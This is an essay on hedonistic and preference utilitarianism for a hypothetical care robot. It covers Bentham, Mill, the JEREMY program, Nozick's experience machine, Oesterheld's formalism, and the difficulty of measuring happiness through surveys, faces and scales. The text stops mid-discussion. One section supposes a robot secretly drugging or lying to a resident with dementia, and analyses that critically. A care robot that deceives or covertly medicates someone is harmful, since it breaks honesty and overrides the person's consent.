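The two accounts can require different actions from a care robot. In an example from the encyclopedia, a refrigerator with a bad bearing whines, and the people in the house get so used to the noise that they stop noticing it. When the whine stops, they notice a glorious silence. Bramble and others say the noise was unpleasant all along. If so, a robot that let the refrigerator whine for a month allowed a month of mild suffering. Feldman answers that nobody can have an experience without being aware of it at the time, so on his view the whine did no harm while nobody noticed it.

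Anna does not enjoy her physiotherapy exercises at all, but she is pleased that she is doing them. Feldman treats enjoying an activity as being pleased that it is happening, so he seems unable to say that Anna has one of these pleasures and lacks the other. A review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises this objection with an example about riding from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The review also points to moods. Ben can be gloomy all day without being gloomy about anything, and psychologists regard a person's usual mood as a major part of how well they feel. A robot that tracked only what Ben was pleased or displeased about would miss this gloom. For a care robot, this seems the more serious problem, because low mood is common and can last for weeks.

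### Bentham's dimensions

A utilitarian needs to know how much pleasure there is, however pleasure is defined. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham listed seven things to consider when measuring it: intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon it comes), fecundity, purity and extent.

Suppose the robot is considering the dance record. Intensity is how strongly Anna would enjoy it, and duration is how long her enjoyment would last. Certainty is how likely she is to enjoy it. Fecundity is the chance that more pleasure will follow, perhaps because the record gets the two of them talking about dance halls over supper. Purity is the chance that no pain will follow, such as the pain of a strained knee if Anna got up to dance. Extent is the number of people affected.

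Some of these seven are not features of the pleasure itself. Bentham said that fecundity and purity strictly belong to the act, since they concern later pleasures and pains, which are counted separately. Certainty is a probability, and extent is a count of people. Heathwood reads Bentham as holding that only intensity and duration determine how good a pleasure is in itself. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, although Bentham's chapter gives no such formula. An hour of enjoyment at intensity 2 would then be as good as half an hour at intensity 4.

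Propinquity, or how soon a pleasure will come, is harder to justify. If tomorrow's concert is as certain as today's, and Anna will enjoy it as much, a hedonist has no obvious reason to count it for less. Bentham defends including propinquity by pointing out that people value property this way, paying more for an estate they will get sooner.

Bentham's procedure for adding up pleasures and pains is easy to turn into a program, but he did not explain how to obtain the numbers it needs. For one person, the procedure adds the values of all the pleasures the act would cause them and subtracts the pains. It repeats this for everyone affected, then adds the balances together.

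### Mill's higher pleasures

Bentham's list does not distinguish a good book from a silly game. He wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin (a children's game) was "of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry." Critics called his view a doctrine fit for swine.

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To compare two pleasures, he would ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the more desirable. If they would not give it up for "any quantity" of the other, it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters. If the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought they would prefer the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments.

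A robot that keeps a single score has trouble representing a pleasure that outweighs any quantity of another. Suppose an hour of poetry is worth 10 and an hour of bingo is worth 1. Then eleven hours of bingo are worth more than an hour of poetry. If we raise the value of poetry to 1,000, it takes 1,001 hours of bingo. Whatever finite value we give an hour of poetry, enough bingo will exceed it.

One repair is to score higher and lower pleasures separately and use the lower score only to break ties in the higher one, as a medal table ranks countries by gold before silver. This rule causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. The robot would read Anna a sonnet that has a one in a thousand chance of moving her rather than run her a warm bath that she will certainly love.

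| Option | Expected higher pleasure | Expected lower pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 0.001 | 0 |
| Bath | 0 | 500 |

The rule ranks the sonnet above the bath, and would still do so if the bath scored five million, so a robot that followed it would almost never run a bath.

Mill's exact wording allows a milder reading. His judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the other that "their nature is capable of." One person can enjoy only so much bingo, perhaps 50,000 hours in a lifetime. If an hour of poetry is worth 60,000 hours of bingo, Anna could never play enough bingo to make up for losing it, and both pleasures can still be measured on a single scale. But utilitarians add up pleasure across people, so if 50,000 people each play bingo for two hours, their 100,000 hours outweigh Anna's hour of poetry.

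A designer who wants both Mill's distinction and a workable score will probably settle for a modest weight, with poetry counting for perhaps three times as much as bingo. To find that weight, Mill would rely on the judgement of residents who know both. He added that even with pains, only people who have felt both can judge which is sharper.

The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that this is no longer hedonism. If two pleasures are equally intense and last equally long but one is still better, something other than pleasure seems to make it better.

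### Building classical utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism adds four commitments to the claim that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. Suppose the robot now has three options, which affect the residents' pleasure as follows.

| Option | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | +6 | −2 | 4 |
| Quiet | −1 | +3 | 2 |
| Soft music | +1 | +1 | 2 |

The starting point is that only outcomes determine which act is right. Without this premise, the robot's lunchtime promise to Ben could require quiet whatever the table contains, and the right act could do less good than another available act.

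Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain count in an outcome. If we drop it, the table may leave out something that matters. Perhaps Ben is using the quiet to learn Italian, and the learning has value beyond his enjoyment of it. The robot would then need a list of the other goods and a way to weigh them against pleasure.

Everyone also counts equally. Gips wrote the general form of a consequentialist evaluation as

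$$\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the pleasure or happiness of person *i* and $w_i$ is the weight that person gets. Classical utilitarians make all the weights equal. If Ben's family pays for the robot and the maker gives him a weight of 3, music scores 0, soft music 4 and quiet 8, so Ben gets his quiet. Without equal weights, we lose impartiality. Gips also considers the egoist, who gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. For a robot that feels nothing, every option would then score zero and every act would be right.

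Some departures from equal weighting are more attractive. Gips mentions giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as an answer to the complaint that utilitarianism can be unjust, and he suspects that most people give extra weight to those they know. The designer must also decide whose welfare to count at all. Bentham wanted to count animals, so a household robot should probably count the family dog.

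The robot then adds the amounts, which gives a definite answer and lets large gains outweigh small losses. If it instead called one option better than another only when that option was better for someone and worse for nobody, it could not rank any of the options in the table, because in every pair Anna does better with one and Ben with the other. Or it could choose the option that is best for whoever does worst, which is soft music, but then no gain to Anna, however large, could make up for Ben's falling from +1 to 0. The benefits of adding depend on a large assumption, that a unit of Anna's pleasure is the same size as a unit of Ben's.

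Finally, the largest total wins. If any total of 2 or more were good enough, all three options would be right and the robot could choose one at random, at a possible cost of two units of pleasure. With every commitment in place, the formula becomes

$$a \text{ is right} \iff \sum_i p_i(o_a) \ge \sum_i p_i(o_b)\ \text{ for every } b \in A$$

and the robot plays the music.

### JEREMY

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe how their program JEREMY does this calculation. The user describes an action, names someone it affects, and picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable," and one of three likelihoods. The program converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8 for "very likely," 0.5 for "somewhat likely" and 0.2 for "not very likely." After the user has done this for every person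 and every action, the program multiplies each pleasure by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, it displays both as equally correct.

Suppose a member of staff uses JEREMY to decide whether to play the music. If it plays, Anna is very likely to find it very pleasurable, and Ben is somewhat likely to find it somewhat displeasurable. If the room stays quiet, Anna is somewhat likely to be somewhat displeased, and Ben is very likely to be somewhat pleased.

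$$\text{Music: } (2 \times 0.8) + (-1 \times 0.5) = 1.6 - 0.5 = 1.1$$

$$\text{Quiet: } (-1 \times 0.5) + (1 \times 0.8) = -0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$$

JEREMY picks music, but music's lead over quiet depends on a single menu choice. If the member of staff had called the music "somewhat pleasurable" for Anna, its total would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, an exact tie with quiet.

Users decide which actions to consider and whom those actions affect, and they estimate the pleasure and its likelihood. JEREMY does only the adding up, which is part of the last of the four items on Gips's list. Its form covers some of Bentham's dimensions (intensity, certainty and extent), but users have to allow for duration and later effects in their heads. The form also takes only one level of pleasure and one likelihood for each person, so it can't easily represent a record that will probably delight Ben but might ruin his day.

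Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people can, given the same data. In their view, an ideal machine would do the arithmetic strictly where people only estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action. The claim about arithmetic is hard to dispute. Impartiality is less secure, because a member of staff who wants music can enter Ben's displeasure as "not very likely", and the machine would then calculate impartially from a biased estimate. Anderson and colleagues later gave up the theory because it can permit violations of individual rights.

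### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which LibreTexts' *Utilitarianism* quotes. Nozick describes a machine that can give you any experience you like by stimulating your brain. You might seem to be finishing a novel or making a friend while your body floated in a tank, wired to the machine. Once inside, you would not know you were there. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

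Nozick expected most people to refuse the machine. If only pleasure is good for us, refusing is a mistake, since the machine can guarantee more pleasure than ordinary life. He thought people would refuse because they want to do certain things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he wrote that someone in the tank is an "indeterminate blob."

Some hedonists accept that plugging in would be good for us and say that our reluctance is irrational. They suggest that people may hesitate because they doubt the machine would work or are thinking of the family they would leave behind. A utilitarian would count the family's unhappiness too.

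These explanations do not help with another version, which Nozick and the philosopher Thomas Nagel both described. Two lives feel exactly the same from the inside, but in one the person has real friends and achievements, and in the other only the appearance of them. Nobody has to choose to enter a tank, yet many people still think the first life goes better. A hedonist has to say that the two lives go equally well.

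Feldman responds that people who prefer the first life are looking at the two lives from outside. If the deception bothers the person living the life, the distress already counts under hedonism, and if it never does, there is nothing to add. This reply works well against someone who is really imagining the moment of finding out, but it is less convincing against someone who understands that the moment never comes and still thinks the deceived person is missing something.

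The experience machine tests whether anything besides pleasure is good, while spite raises the separate question of whether all pleasure is good. Suppose Ben asks for the shipping forecast mainly because he knows Anna can't stand it. If his enjoyment scores +2 and her irritation −1, a classical utilitarian robot turns on the radio. Heathwood suggests that people who object may be confusing two judgements, since Ben's pleasure can be morally bad and still be good for Ben. We may find it offensive precisely because he gains from being unkind. This is a fair defence of hedonism as a theory of what is good for Ben, but it doesn't change the robot's decision.

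### A robot that sedates or deceives

A care robot can face a choice similar to the one posed by Nozick's tank, and some robots already handle medication. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes programming Nao, a small humanoid robot, to bring patients their medicine, remind them to take it, and email an overseer if refusing it could harm them.

Suppose Ben's memory is failing. On some afternoons he forgets that his wife has died and asks when she will be home. The robot can slip a drug into his tea, tell him she is at her sister's and will ring tomorrow, or tell him the truth and sit with him while he grieves. He will have forgotten by the next day, whichever it chooses.

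An ordinary sedative would put Ben to sleep. Hedonists give dreamless sleep a score of zero, so it is better than an afternoon of grief but worse than a pleasant one. A drug that would leave him awake and mildly contented is the hard case. If the drug scores +4, the lie +2 and the truth −3, a hedonist robot would put the drug in his tea.

A hedonist can first reply that the calculation leaves out possible harms. The drug may make Ben fall, or sleep through supper with Anna. His daughter may find out about the lie and be distraught, and other residents may stop believing the robot. If a manufacturer installs the same policy in ten thousand homes, some families are certain to discover it. This defence is probably strong enough to rule out secret drugging today. But it gets weaker as drugs become safer and robots get better at lying, and many people think the drugging would be wrong even if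 it had no side effects and nobody ever found out.

The drugged afternoon also resembles an objection to hedonism in Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates describes a life of pleasure without memory of past pleasures, anticipation of future ones or awareness of present ones, and calls it the life of an oyster. Hedonists can reply that people who remember and look forward to things usually have more pleasure, so hedonists already have a reason to favour a clear head. That may not be true for Ben, whose memories this afternoon are mostly painful.

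Another defence changes the theory. Feldman developed a version of hedonism that adjusts the value of a pleasure for truth, so that being pleased about something false counts for less. If the robot discounts such pleasures by three quarters, the lie's score falls from +2 to +0.5. The adjustment does not lower the value of Ben's drugged contentment, which is not about anything false and may not be about anything at all. Feldman did not think that false pleasures required the adjustment, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that such adjusted theories abandon the guiding idea of hedonism, that a life is better only by containing more pleasure or less pain.

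The remaining option is to accept the result, at least for the lie. This is less outrageous than it sounds, because telling Ben the truth makes him learn of his wife's death as if for the first time, perhaps twice a week, and leaves him with no lasting knowledge. Many kind people would tell him she was at her sister's. Far fewer would drug his tea, although by the numbers above, that would do him twice as much good as the lie. Hedonists find this difference hard to explain without appealing to side effects.

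### Preferences and objective lists

Two other theories of the good fit the tea example better. On a preference theory, a person's life goes better when the world is as they want it to be. The lie makes Ben believe that his wife is coming home, but it does not satisfy his wish to have her there. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people in themselves, whether or not people want or enjoy them. Heathwood's examples include friendship, knowledge, health, achievement and freedom, and most such lists would also include pleasure.

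A preference theorist ranks the robot's options by what Ben wants. Suppose that before his memory failed, he made it clear that he strongly objected to being drugged. In one version of the story he also wanted the truth, however painful, and in the other he wanted people to say whatever would comfort him. The objective list in the table gives knowledge and freedom more weight than an afternoon's pleasure.

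| Theory of the good | Ben wanted the truth | Ben wanted comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Drug, lie, truth | Drug, lie, truth |
| Preference satisfaction | Truth, lie, drug | Lie, truth, drug |
| Objective list | Truth, lie, drug | Truth, lie, drug |

Only the preference theorist's ranking changes with Ben's wishes, which seems to be a point in the theory's favour. But this afternoon Ben wants to stop feeling frightened and is not thinking about what he said years ago, so the designer has to decide whether his earlier or his present preferences count. People also want things that do them no good when they get them, and things that have nothing to do with their own lives. If Ben wants a stranger he once met on a train to prosper, and she does, it is odd to say that his own life has improved.

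The objective list protects Ben from drugs and lies even if he would welcome them, but somebody has to write the list and set the weights. A robot working from someone else's list might read history to Ben every afternoon because knowledge is on the list, even though he is bored. Hedonists object most strongly to this, since it is hard to see how something he doesn't enjoy can be making his life better.

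Either theory can replace hedonism while the rest of the structure stays the same. If we still weight everyone equally, add up the values and choose the outcome with the largest total, but let $p_i$ stand for how far the outcome satisfies person *i*'s preferences, we get preference utilitarianism. Caspar Oesterheld argues for building it into machines in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. People often object to a proposed machine ethics by describing a terrible result and adding that nobody wants it. Oesterheld answers that if nobody wants it, a machine that satisfies preferences will not bring it about. This answer covers only results that nobody wants. If Ben's exhausted relatives and the night staff would all prefer him drugged, their preferences also count in the sum.

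### Oesterheld's formal version

JEREMY relies on a human user to say who is affected and what they would like. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to define preference utilitarianism without that help, starting only from a physical world. He used cellular automata as a simple model of physics. These are collections of cells that each have one of a few states and change at every time step according to a fixed rule. Such a world contains only patterns of cells, which he calls structures, and none of them is labelled as a person.

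The first task is to find out what a structure wants. Oesterheld imagines that someone chose the structure in order to make the world score well on some utility function *u*, and asks how probable each *u* is, given the structure *s*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(s \mid u)$ is high if *s* is unusually good at promoting *u*, and low if many other structures would promote *u* just as well. A stone therefore does not count as wanting to roll downhill merely because it rolls downhill. $P(u)$ is the plausibility of the goal before looking at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for simpler goals. A structure with no real purpose should have nearly all its probability on functions that give every outcome the same value, which make no difference to any choice.

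A simpler version, set in the sitting room, might use Ben's behaviour as the evidence. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to Ben wanting quiet and wanting music. It puts a record on, and he leaves. He would leave 60% of the time if he wanted quiet and 10% of the time if he wanted music.

$$P(\text{wants quiet} \mid \text{leaves}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.30}{0.35} \approx 0.86$$

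The robot does not have to decide which hypothesis is true, because Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare as the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. If each hypothesis assigns a utility of 1 to the afternoon Ben would want and 0 to the other, quiet is worth 0.86 to him and music 0.14.

The last step adds up the welfare of every structure at every moment. With *h* for the whole history of the world and *i* for the time step, the total is

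$$\sum_i \sum_{s} \sum_u P(u \mid s \text{ at } i)\,u(h)$$

Machines should then aim for the history with the highest total. This sum is like Gips's, except that nobody has to supply a list of people or their scores.

No robot could use the formula, which Oesterheld says is incomputable even for a simulated cellular automaton and would require information about every particle if applied to the real world. The sums have infinitely many terms, so they may have no finite value or may change with the order of addition. He also warns that enormous numbers of trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is difficult to check because nobody can compute the formula. He doesn't solve the problem of comparing one individual's utility with another's, either. Doubling all the numbers in Ben's utility function doubles his influence on the sum without changing his preferences.

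## Measuring one person's happiness

JEREMY's users typed in how much pleasure each person would feel, and Oesterheld's formula defined welfare but included no practical way to find it. A robot working in a home would have to estimate the residents' feelings from something it can observe. Every known way of putting a number on a feeling relies on a proxy, which is something measurable, such as heart rate or a survey score, used in place of happiness.

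### From vital signs to happiness

The Utilibot was only a design. Cloos proposed that its first version score the resident's health rather than their feelings, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. The resident would wear a wireless unit, developed by NASA, that sends the robot their electrocardiogram, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen.

Networks of probabilities connect these readings to the robot's actions. One network tracks the resident's health and estimates, for example, how likely a stroke is in someone with high blood pressure and sudden numbness. Another covers the house, including the probability of a fall on a wet floor and a map of where accidents are likely. A third combines both with the robot's possible actions and the utility of each result. A planner works out the best action for every state the robot might get into, so it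 can handle a sequence of decisions as well as a single one. Before mopping, the robot might check the resident's calendar or ask whether they will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

Even health is harder to measure than this suggests. Cloos wanted the robot to respond to a stroke by calling an ambulance and giving oxygen and aspirin. First-aid guidelines now advise against aspirin for a suspected stroke, because bleeding causes some strokes and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. None of the NASA unit's readings can show whether a clot or a bleed caused the stroke.

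The scale is also partly arbitrary, because somebody has to choose the numbers between its top and bottom. Cloos thought it avoided arbitrariness because the best value of a vital sign, such as a blood pressure of 120/80, is a fact about the human body. But that fact settles only the top of the scale, and death settles the bottom. For the numbers in between, he suggested −800 for a high fever of 104°F (40°C), compared with −1000 for a temperature of 108°F (42°C) or more, which he treated as fatal. Suppose a drug cures the fever completely in 15% of patients and kills the other 85%.

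$$EU(\text{drug}) = 0.15 \times 1000 + 0.85 \times (-1000) = -700$$

Since −700 is better than −800, the robot gives the drug. Cloos offered −800 only as an illustration, and a planner that looked far enough ahead would take into account that most fevers pass. Still, a person has to assign a value like −800, because the thermometer measures only the temperature, in this case 104.

The second version of the Utilibot was to measure pleasure and pain. Cloos borrowed the idea of experienced utility from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used the term for how good or bad an experience feels while it is happening. Cloos suggested measuring it with a questionnaire such as the RAND 36-item health survey. Many of the survey's questions are about the past four weeks, so the answers depend on what the resident remembers. The second Utilibot would also allow for sensor error by assigning probabilities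 to states it could not observe. This works well for a faulty thermometer, because engineers can find its typical error by comparing it with a better one, but they have no better instrument to compare a pleasure questionnaire with.

The third version was to use well-being as an approximation of happiness. Cloos reasoned that much of our happiness depends on other people, so he added a second person to the calculation, along with tools from game theory. He did not say how the robot would measure either person's happiness.

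### Asking people

The simplest way to measure a person's happiness is to ask them. Researchers often ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks hundreds of thousands of people questions like this. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, people instead choose from very happy, pretty happy and not too happy.

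Anna may be satisfied with her life as a whole but miserable on a particular afternoon. To measure how people feel at a given moment, researchers use experience sampling, in which they contact people at random times and ask how they feel. Killingsworth and Gilbert's *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010) used a phone app to collect ratings from 2,250 adults as they went about their day. A care robot is well placed to use this method because it is already in the room with the person.

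If the robot asks Anna every ten minutes how she is enjoying the piano, the interruptions will make her enjoy it less. People also give polite answers, perhaps even to robots, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to answer. The context of a question can also affect the answer. In the General Social Survey, the happiness question has followed one about the respondent's marriage in every year except 1972, which could easily change what people have in mind when they reply.

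Despite these faults, asking Anna how she feels is hard to replace, because only she has those feelings and other methods have to be checked against what she says.

### Heart rate and other bodily signals

A wristband can record Anna's pulse all afternoon without disturbing her. Suppose it rises from 72 to 95 during the dance record. She may be delighted, frightened or just dancing. Pulse and sweating mostly show how worked up a person is, and people get worked up about both good and bad things. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel and colleagues, 2018) pooled about 200 laboratory studies of such signals and found no distinctive bodily pattern for any emotion.

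Measuring happiness without asking people about it would be hard even with better sensors or a brain scanner. As Kaiser and Oswald (2022) explain in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, a scientist who wants to show that happiness appears in some part of the brain or the bloodstream has to find the signal that goes with reported happiness, and so has to assume at the start that the reports mean something. A robot could learn over several weeks how Anna's pulse relates to her ratings and then ask her less often, but any faults in the ratings would carry over into its estimates.

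### Faces and voices

People read each other's faces constantly, so a camera seems a natural choice for a care robot. Much of the software that reads emotions from faces assumes that each emotion has its own expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face (reliability) and whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion (specificity).

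They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. For example, they describe two studies of fighters who had just won their matches. Researchers looked for the smile that raises the cheeks as well as the lips, which many psychologists regard as the genuine one. They saw it in 8 of 55 winners in one study, always during a social interaction, and in 25 of 119 in the other. A robot that relied on that smile would have missed the happiness of most of the winners.

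Barrett and colleagues did not settle the question. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes a later experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, in which researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces evidently carry information about feelings. But a care robot has only one person's face to go on, and a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to what that person is feeling at a given moment.

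Recent tests show that software for recognising emotions from faces can misread people who are quiet. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed the faces of 24 passengers during the ride that researchers expected to cause the most discomfort, with brisk cornering and a pedestrian crossing in front. The software classified 15 of the 24 as neutral throughout. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) reports the opposite mistake. When people talking with an AI system said they felt attentive, the software labelled their faces as disgusted in five of the eight cases. In most of the nine cases where people said they felt calm, it labelled them as angry, disgusted or sad. These samples are tiny, but the mistake is plausible because people who are concentrating often look stern.

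This matters for Anna because most of the pleasures of a quiet afternoon don't show on the face. A robot that mistook her expression over a crossword for disgust might take the crossword away. It would do better to compare her expression with her usual one, and ask her if it is unusual.

Judging happiness from a person's voice is not much easier. People tend to speak louder and at a higher pitch when they are excited, whether pleasantly or not, and Ben may be shouting because his hearing aid is off.

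### What European law allows

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. According to the Act's preamble, such systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and do not generalise well. Barrett and colleagues reached a very similar conclusion.

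The care home where Anna and Ben live is also the nurses' workplace. The Commission interprets the ban as protecting staff and not customers, so a robot is probably allowed to read Anna's face but not her nurse's. Emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk under the Act and is subject to requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Whoever deploys the system must also tell people that it is being used on them.

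The Act does not treat pain or tiredness as emotions, so its rules on emotion recognition do not restrict a robot that looks for signs of pain. The rules also allow a robot to ask people how they feel. A utilitarian robot is supposed to count the nurse's happiness as much as Anna's, and in Europe it will generally have to ask the nurse how happy she is.

### Three steps on a scale

Suppose the robot asks everyone in the home how happy they are, and they all answer on a three-point scale, where 1 is unhappy, 2 is fairly happy and 3 is very happy. Playing music leaves Ben at 1 and Anna at 3, while keeping the room quiet leaves them both at 2, so each option totals 4.

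The tie depends on the steps being equally far apart. If the scale is ordinal rather than cardinal, we can replace the numbers with any others that keep the same order. If very happy is much better than fairly happy, the numbers 1, 2 and 5 may be more accurate, while 1, 2 and 2.5 would suit someone who thinks avoiding unhappiness matters most.

| Labels for the three steps | Music (steps 1 and 3) | Quiet (both at step 2) | Higher total |
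|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 4 | Music |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Quiet |

Anna's and Ben's answers are the same in every row. The table also assumes that they both mean the same thing by each step, which is a separate problem. But the spacing between steps matters even for one person. The same three rows would apply if the robot had to choose whether Anna has a bad Monday and a wonderful Tuesday or two fairly happy days.

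Some comparisons stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the steps in order. If music left Anna at 3 and Ben at 2, it would beat quiet under any such labels, because Anna would be on a higher step than with quiet and nobody would be on a lower one.

### Bond and Lang's critique

Economists had worried for decades about the spacing of the steps on happiness scales. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argued that the problem affects practically every finding based on such scales. They noted that each answer covers a range of feelings. People who only just count as very happy and people who are ecstatic may give the same answer, "very happy".

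A researcher can hardly ever rank the average happiness of two groups without some assumption about those ranges. At a minimum, the ranking requires that nobody in the happier group gives the lowest answer and nobody in the other group gives the highest. For the robot to conclude that Anna is happier with music, she must never have answered "not too happy" on an afternoon with music or "very happy" on an afternoon without it.

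Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang showed that this does not help unless the two curves are equally wide. Suppose a group's happiness has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the researcher's scale. We can replace each person's happiness $h$ with $e^{ch}$, where $c$ is a positive number. This keeps everybody in the same order but stretches the upper end of the scale, and the new mean is

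$$\exp\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The average now depends partly on the standard deviation. Suppose Anna's quiet afternoons have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while her musical afternoons have a lower mean of 0.8 but a higher standard deviation of 1.2. With $c = 1$, the quiet afternoons average $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and the musical ones $e^{1.52} \approx 4.57$. Music is now better, although the ranking of her individual afternoons hasn't changed.

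In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) had already applied stretches of this kind to nine well-known findings and could reverse all nine. In a comparison of countries, Nigeria came first when they stretched the upper end of the scale until happiness was about as unequal as American wealth, and last when they stretched the lower end by the same amount. They also re-examined an estimate that a percentage point of unemployment lowers national happiness about 1.7 times as much as a percentage point of inflation. A mild stretch at the upper end made the two effects equal.

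Some of these stretches are hard to take seriously as descriptions of feelings. Bond and Lang anticipated this objection and answered that a researcher who prefers the bell curve has no better evidence for it. The burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who wants to use the numbers, including the designers of a robot that adds them up.

### What the replies have shown

Kaiser and Oswald checked whether people who gave a low rating to their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, quit or go to hospital in the following year. They used several decades of data on roughly 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts that included income, education and marital status. Some of the margins were very small. For German house moves, for example, the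 score explained 9.1% of the variation and the other facts explained 8.9%.

They also found that the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line as reported satisfaction rose, and took this as a sign that people space their answers fairly evenly. This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are evenly spaced. Suppose ratings rise with the square root of real satisfaction, and the chance of leaving falls with that same square root. A graph of leaving against ratings would then be straight, even though the ratings were unevenly spaced.

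Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, tried to use response times to detect differences in happiness among people who give the same answer. Someone who is clearly happy should say so faster than someone who is close to the boundary between two answers. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, those who gave a more extreme answer to a follow-up question had answered the original question faster. With only two possible answers, response times were enough to rank groups on some questions, such as satisfaction with work. For overall happiness they were enough in only some comparisons, and with three possible answers they never were. A care robot could easily time Anna's replies, but it would have to allow for how slowly she answers ordinary questions. Yes-or-no questions would suit the method better than a scale from 0 to 10.

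*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that "ordinal or cardinal?" is too narrow a question, and that we should ask how close to cardinal people's answers are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, which they updated in June 2026, have done the most to answer it. They had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States arrange the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, to show how far apart they had taken them to be when they rated their lives. Kaiser and Lepinteur then measured how uneven the gaps were. With $\Delta$ for the list of gaps,

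$$C = \frac{\text{SD}(\Delta)}{\text{maxSD}(\Delta)}$$

Here SD is the standard deviation of the gaps and maxSD is the largest it could be. $C$ is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was about 0.17, and very few people were above 0.5. By the same formula, the labels 1, 2 and 5 in the music example score 0.5 and the labels 1, 2 and 2.5 score 0.33, so both are more uneven than the average person's scale. (The tie between music and quiet would still break with much smaller differences, as any exact tie would.)

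People may be no better at reporting the spacing of their feelings than at reporting the feelings themselves. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore also asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with their actual heights. The unevenness was about 0.14. This is reassuring if people use numbers for happiness as they do for height, but nobody can check that directly.

They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but only about 25% if the relabelling was no more uneven than people's scales usually are. Almost none of the main results that had been statistically significant reversed within that limit. Bond and Lang were right that reversals are possible in principle, but reversing the better-supported findings would require a more uneven scale than people seem to use.

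Estimates of trade-offs were much less reliable. In one large American dataset, assuming equal spacing implied that an unemployed person would need about $226,000 a year to make up for the loss in well-being. With realistic unevenness, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A utilitarian robot would have to weigh such trade-offs all the time. After enough afternoons, it could be fairly confident that Anna is happier with music than without it, but it would have much less reason to believe that an extra hour of music makes up for a twenty-minute wait for her painkillers.

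Bond and Lang tested whether different groups turn their feelings into answers in the same way, and rejected this whenever the data allowed a test. Evenly spaced answers do not solve this problem, which also affects comparisons between Anna's answers this year and last year. Since nobody can observe a feeling apart from its effects, critics can always say that all this evidence concerns how people use numbers rather than what they feel.

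### Pain as people feel it and as they remember it

So far the robot has been trying to find out how good an afternoon is for Anna. Kahneman's experiments suggest there may be two answers, one during the afternoon and another when she looks back on it.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of the 32 chose it.

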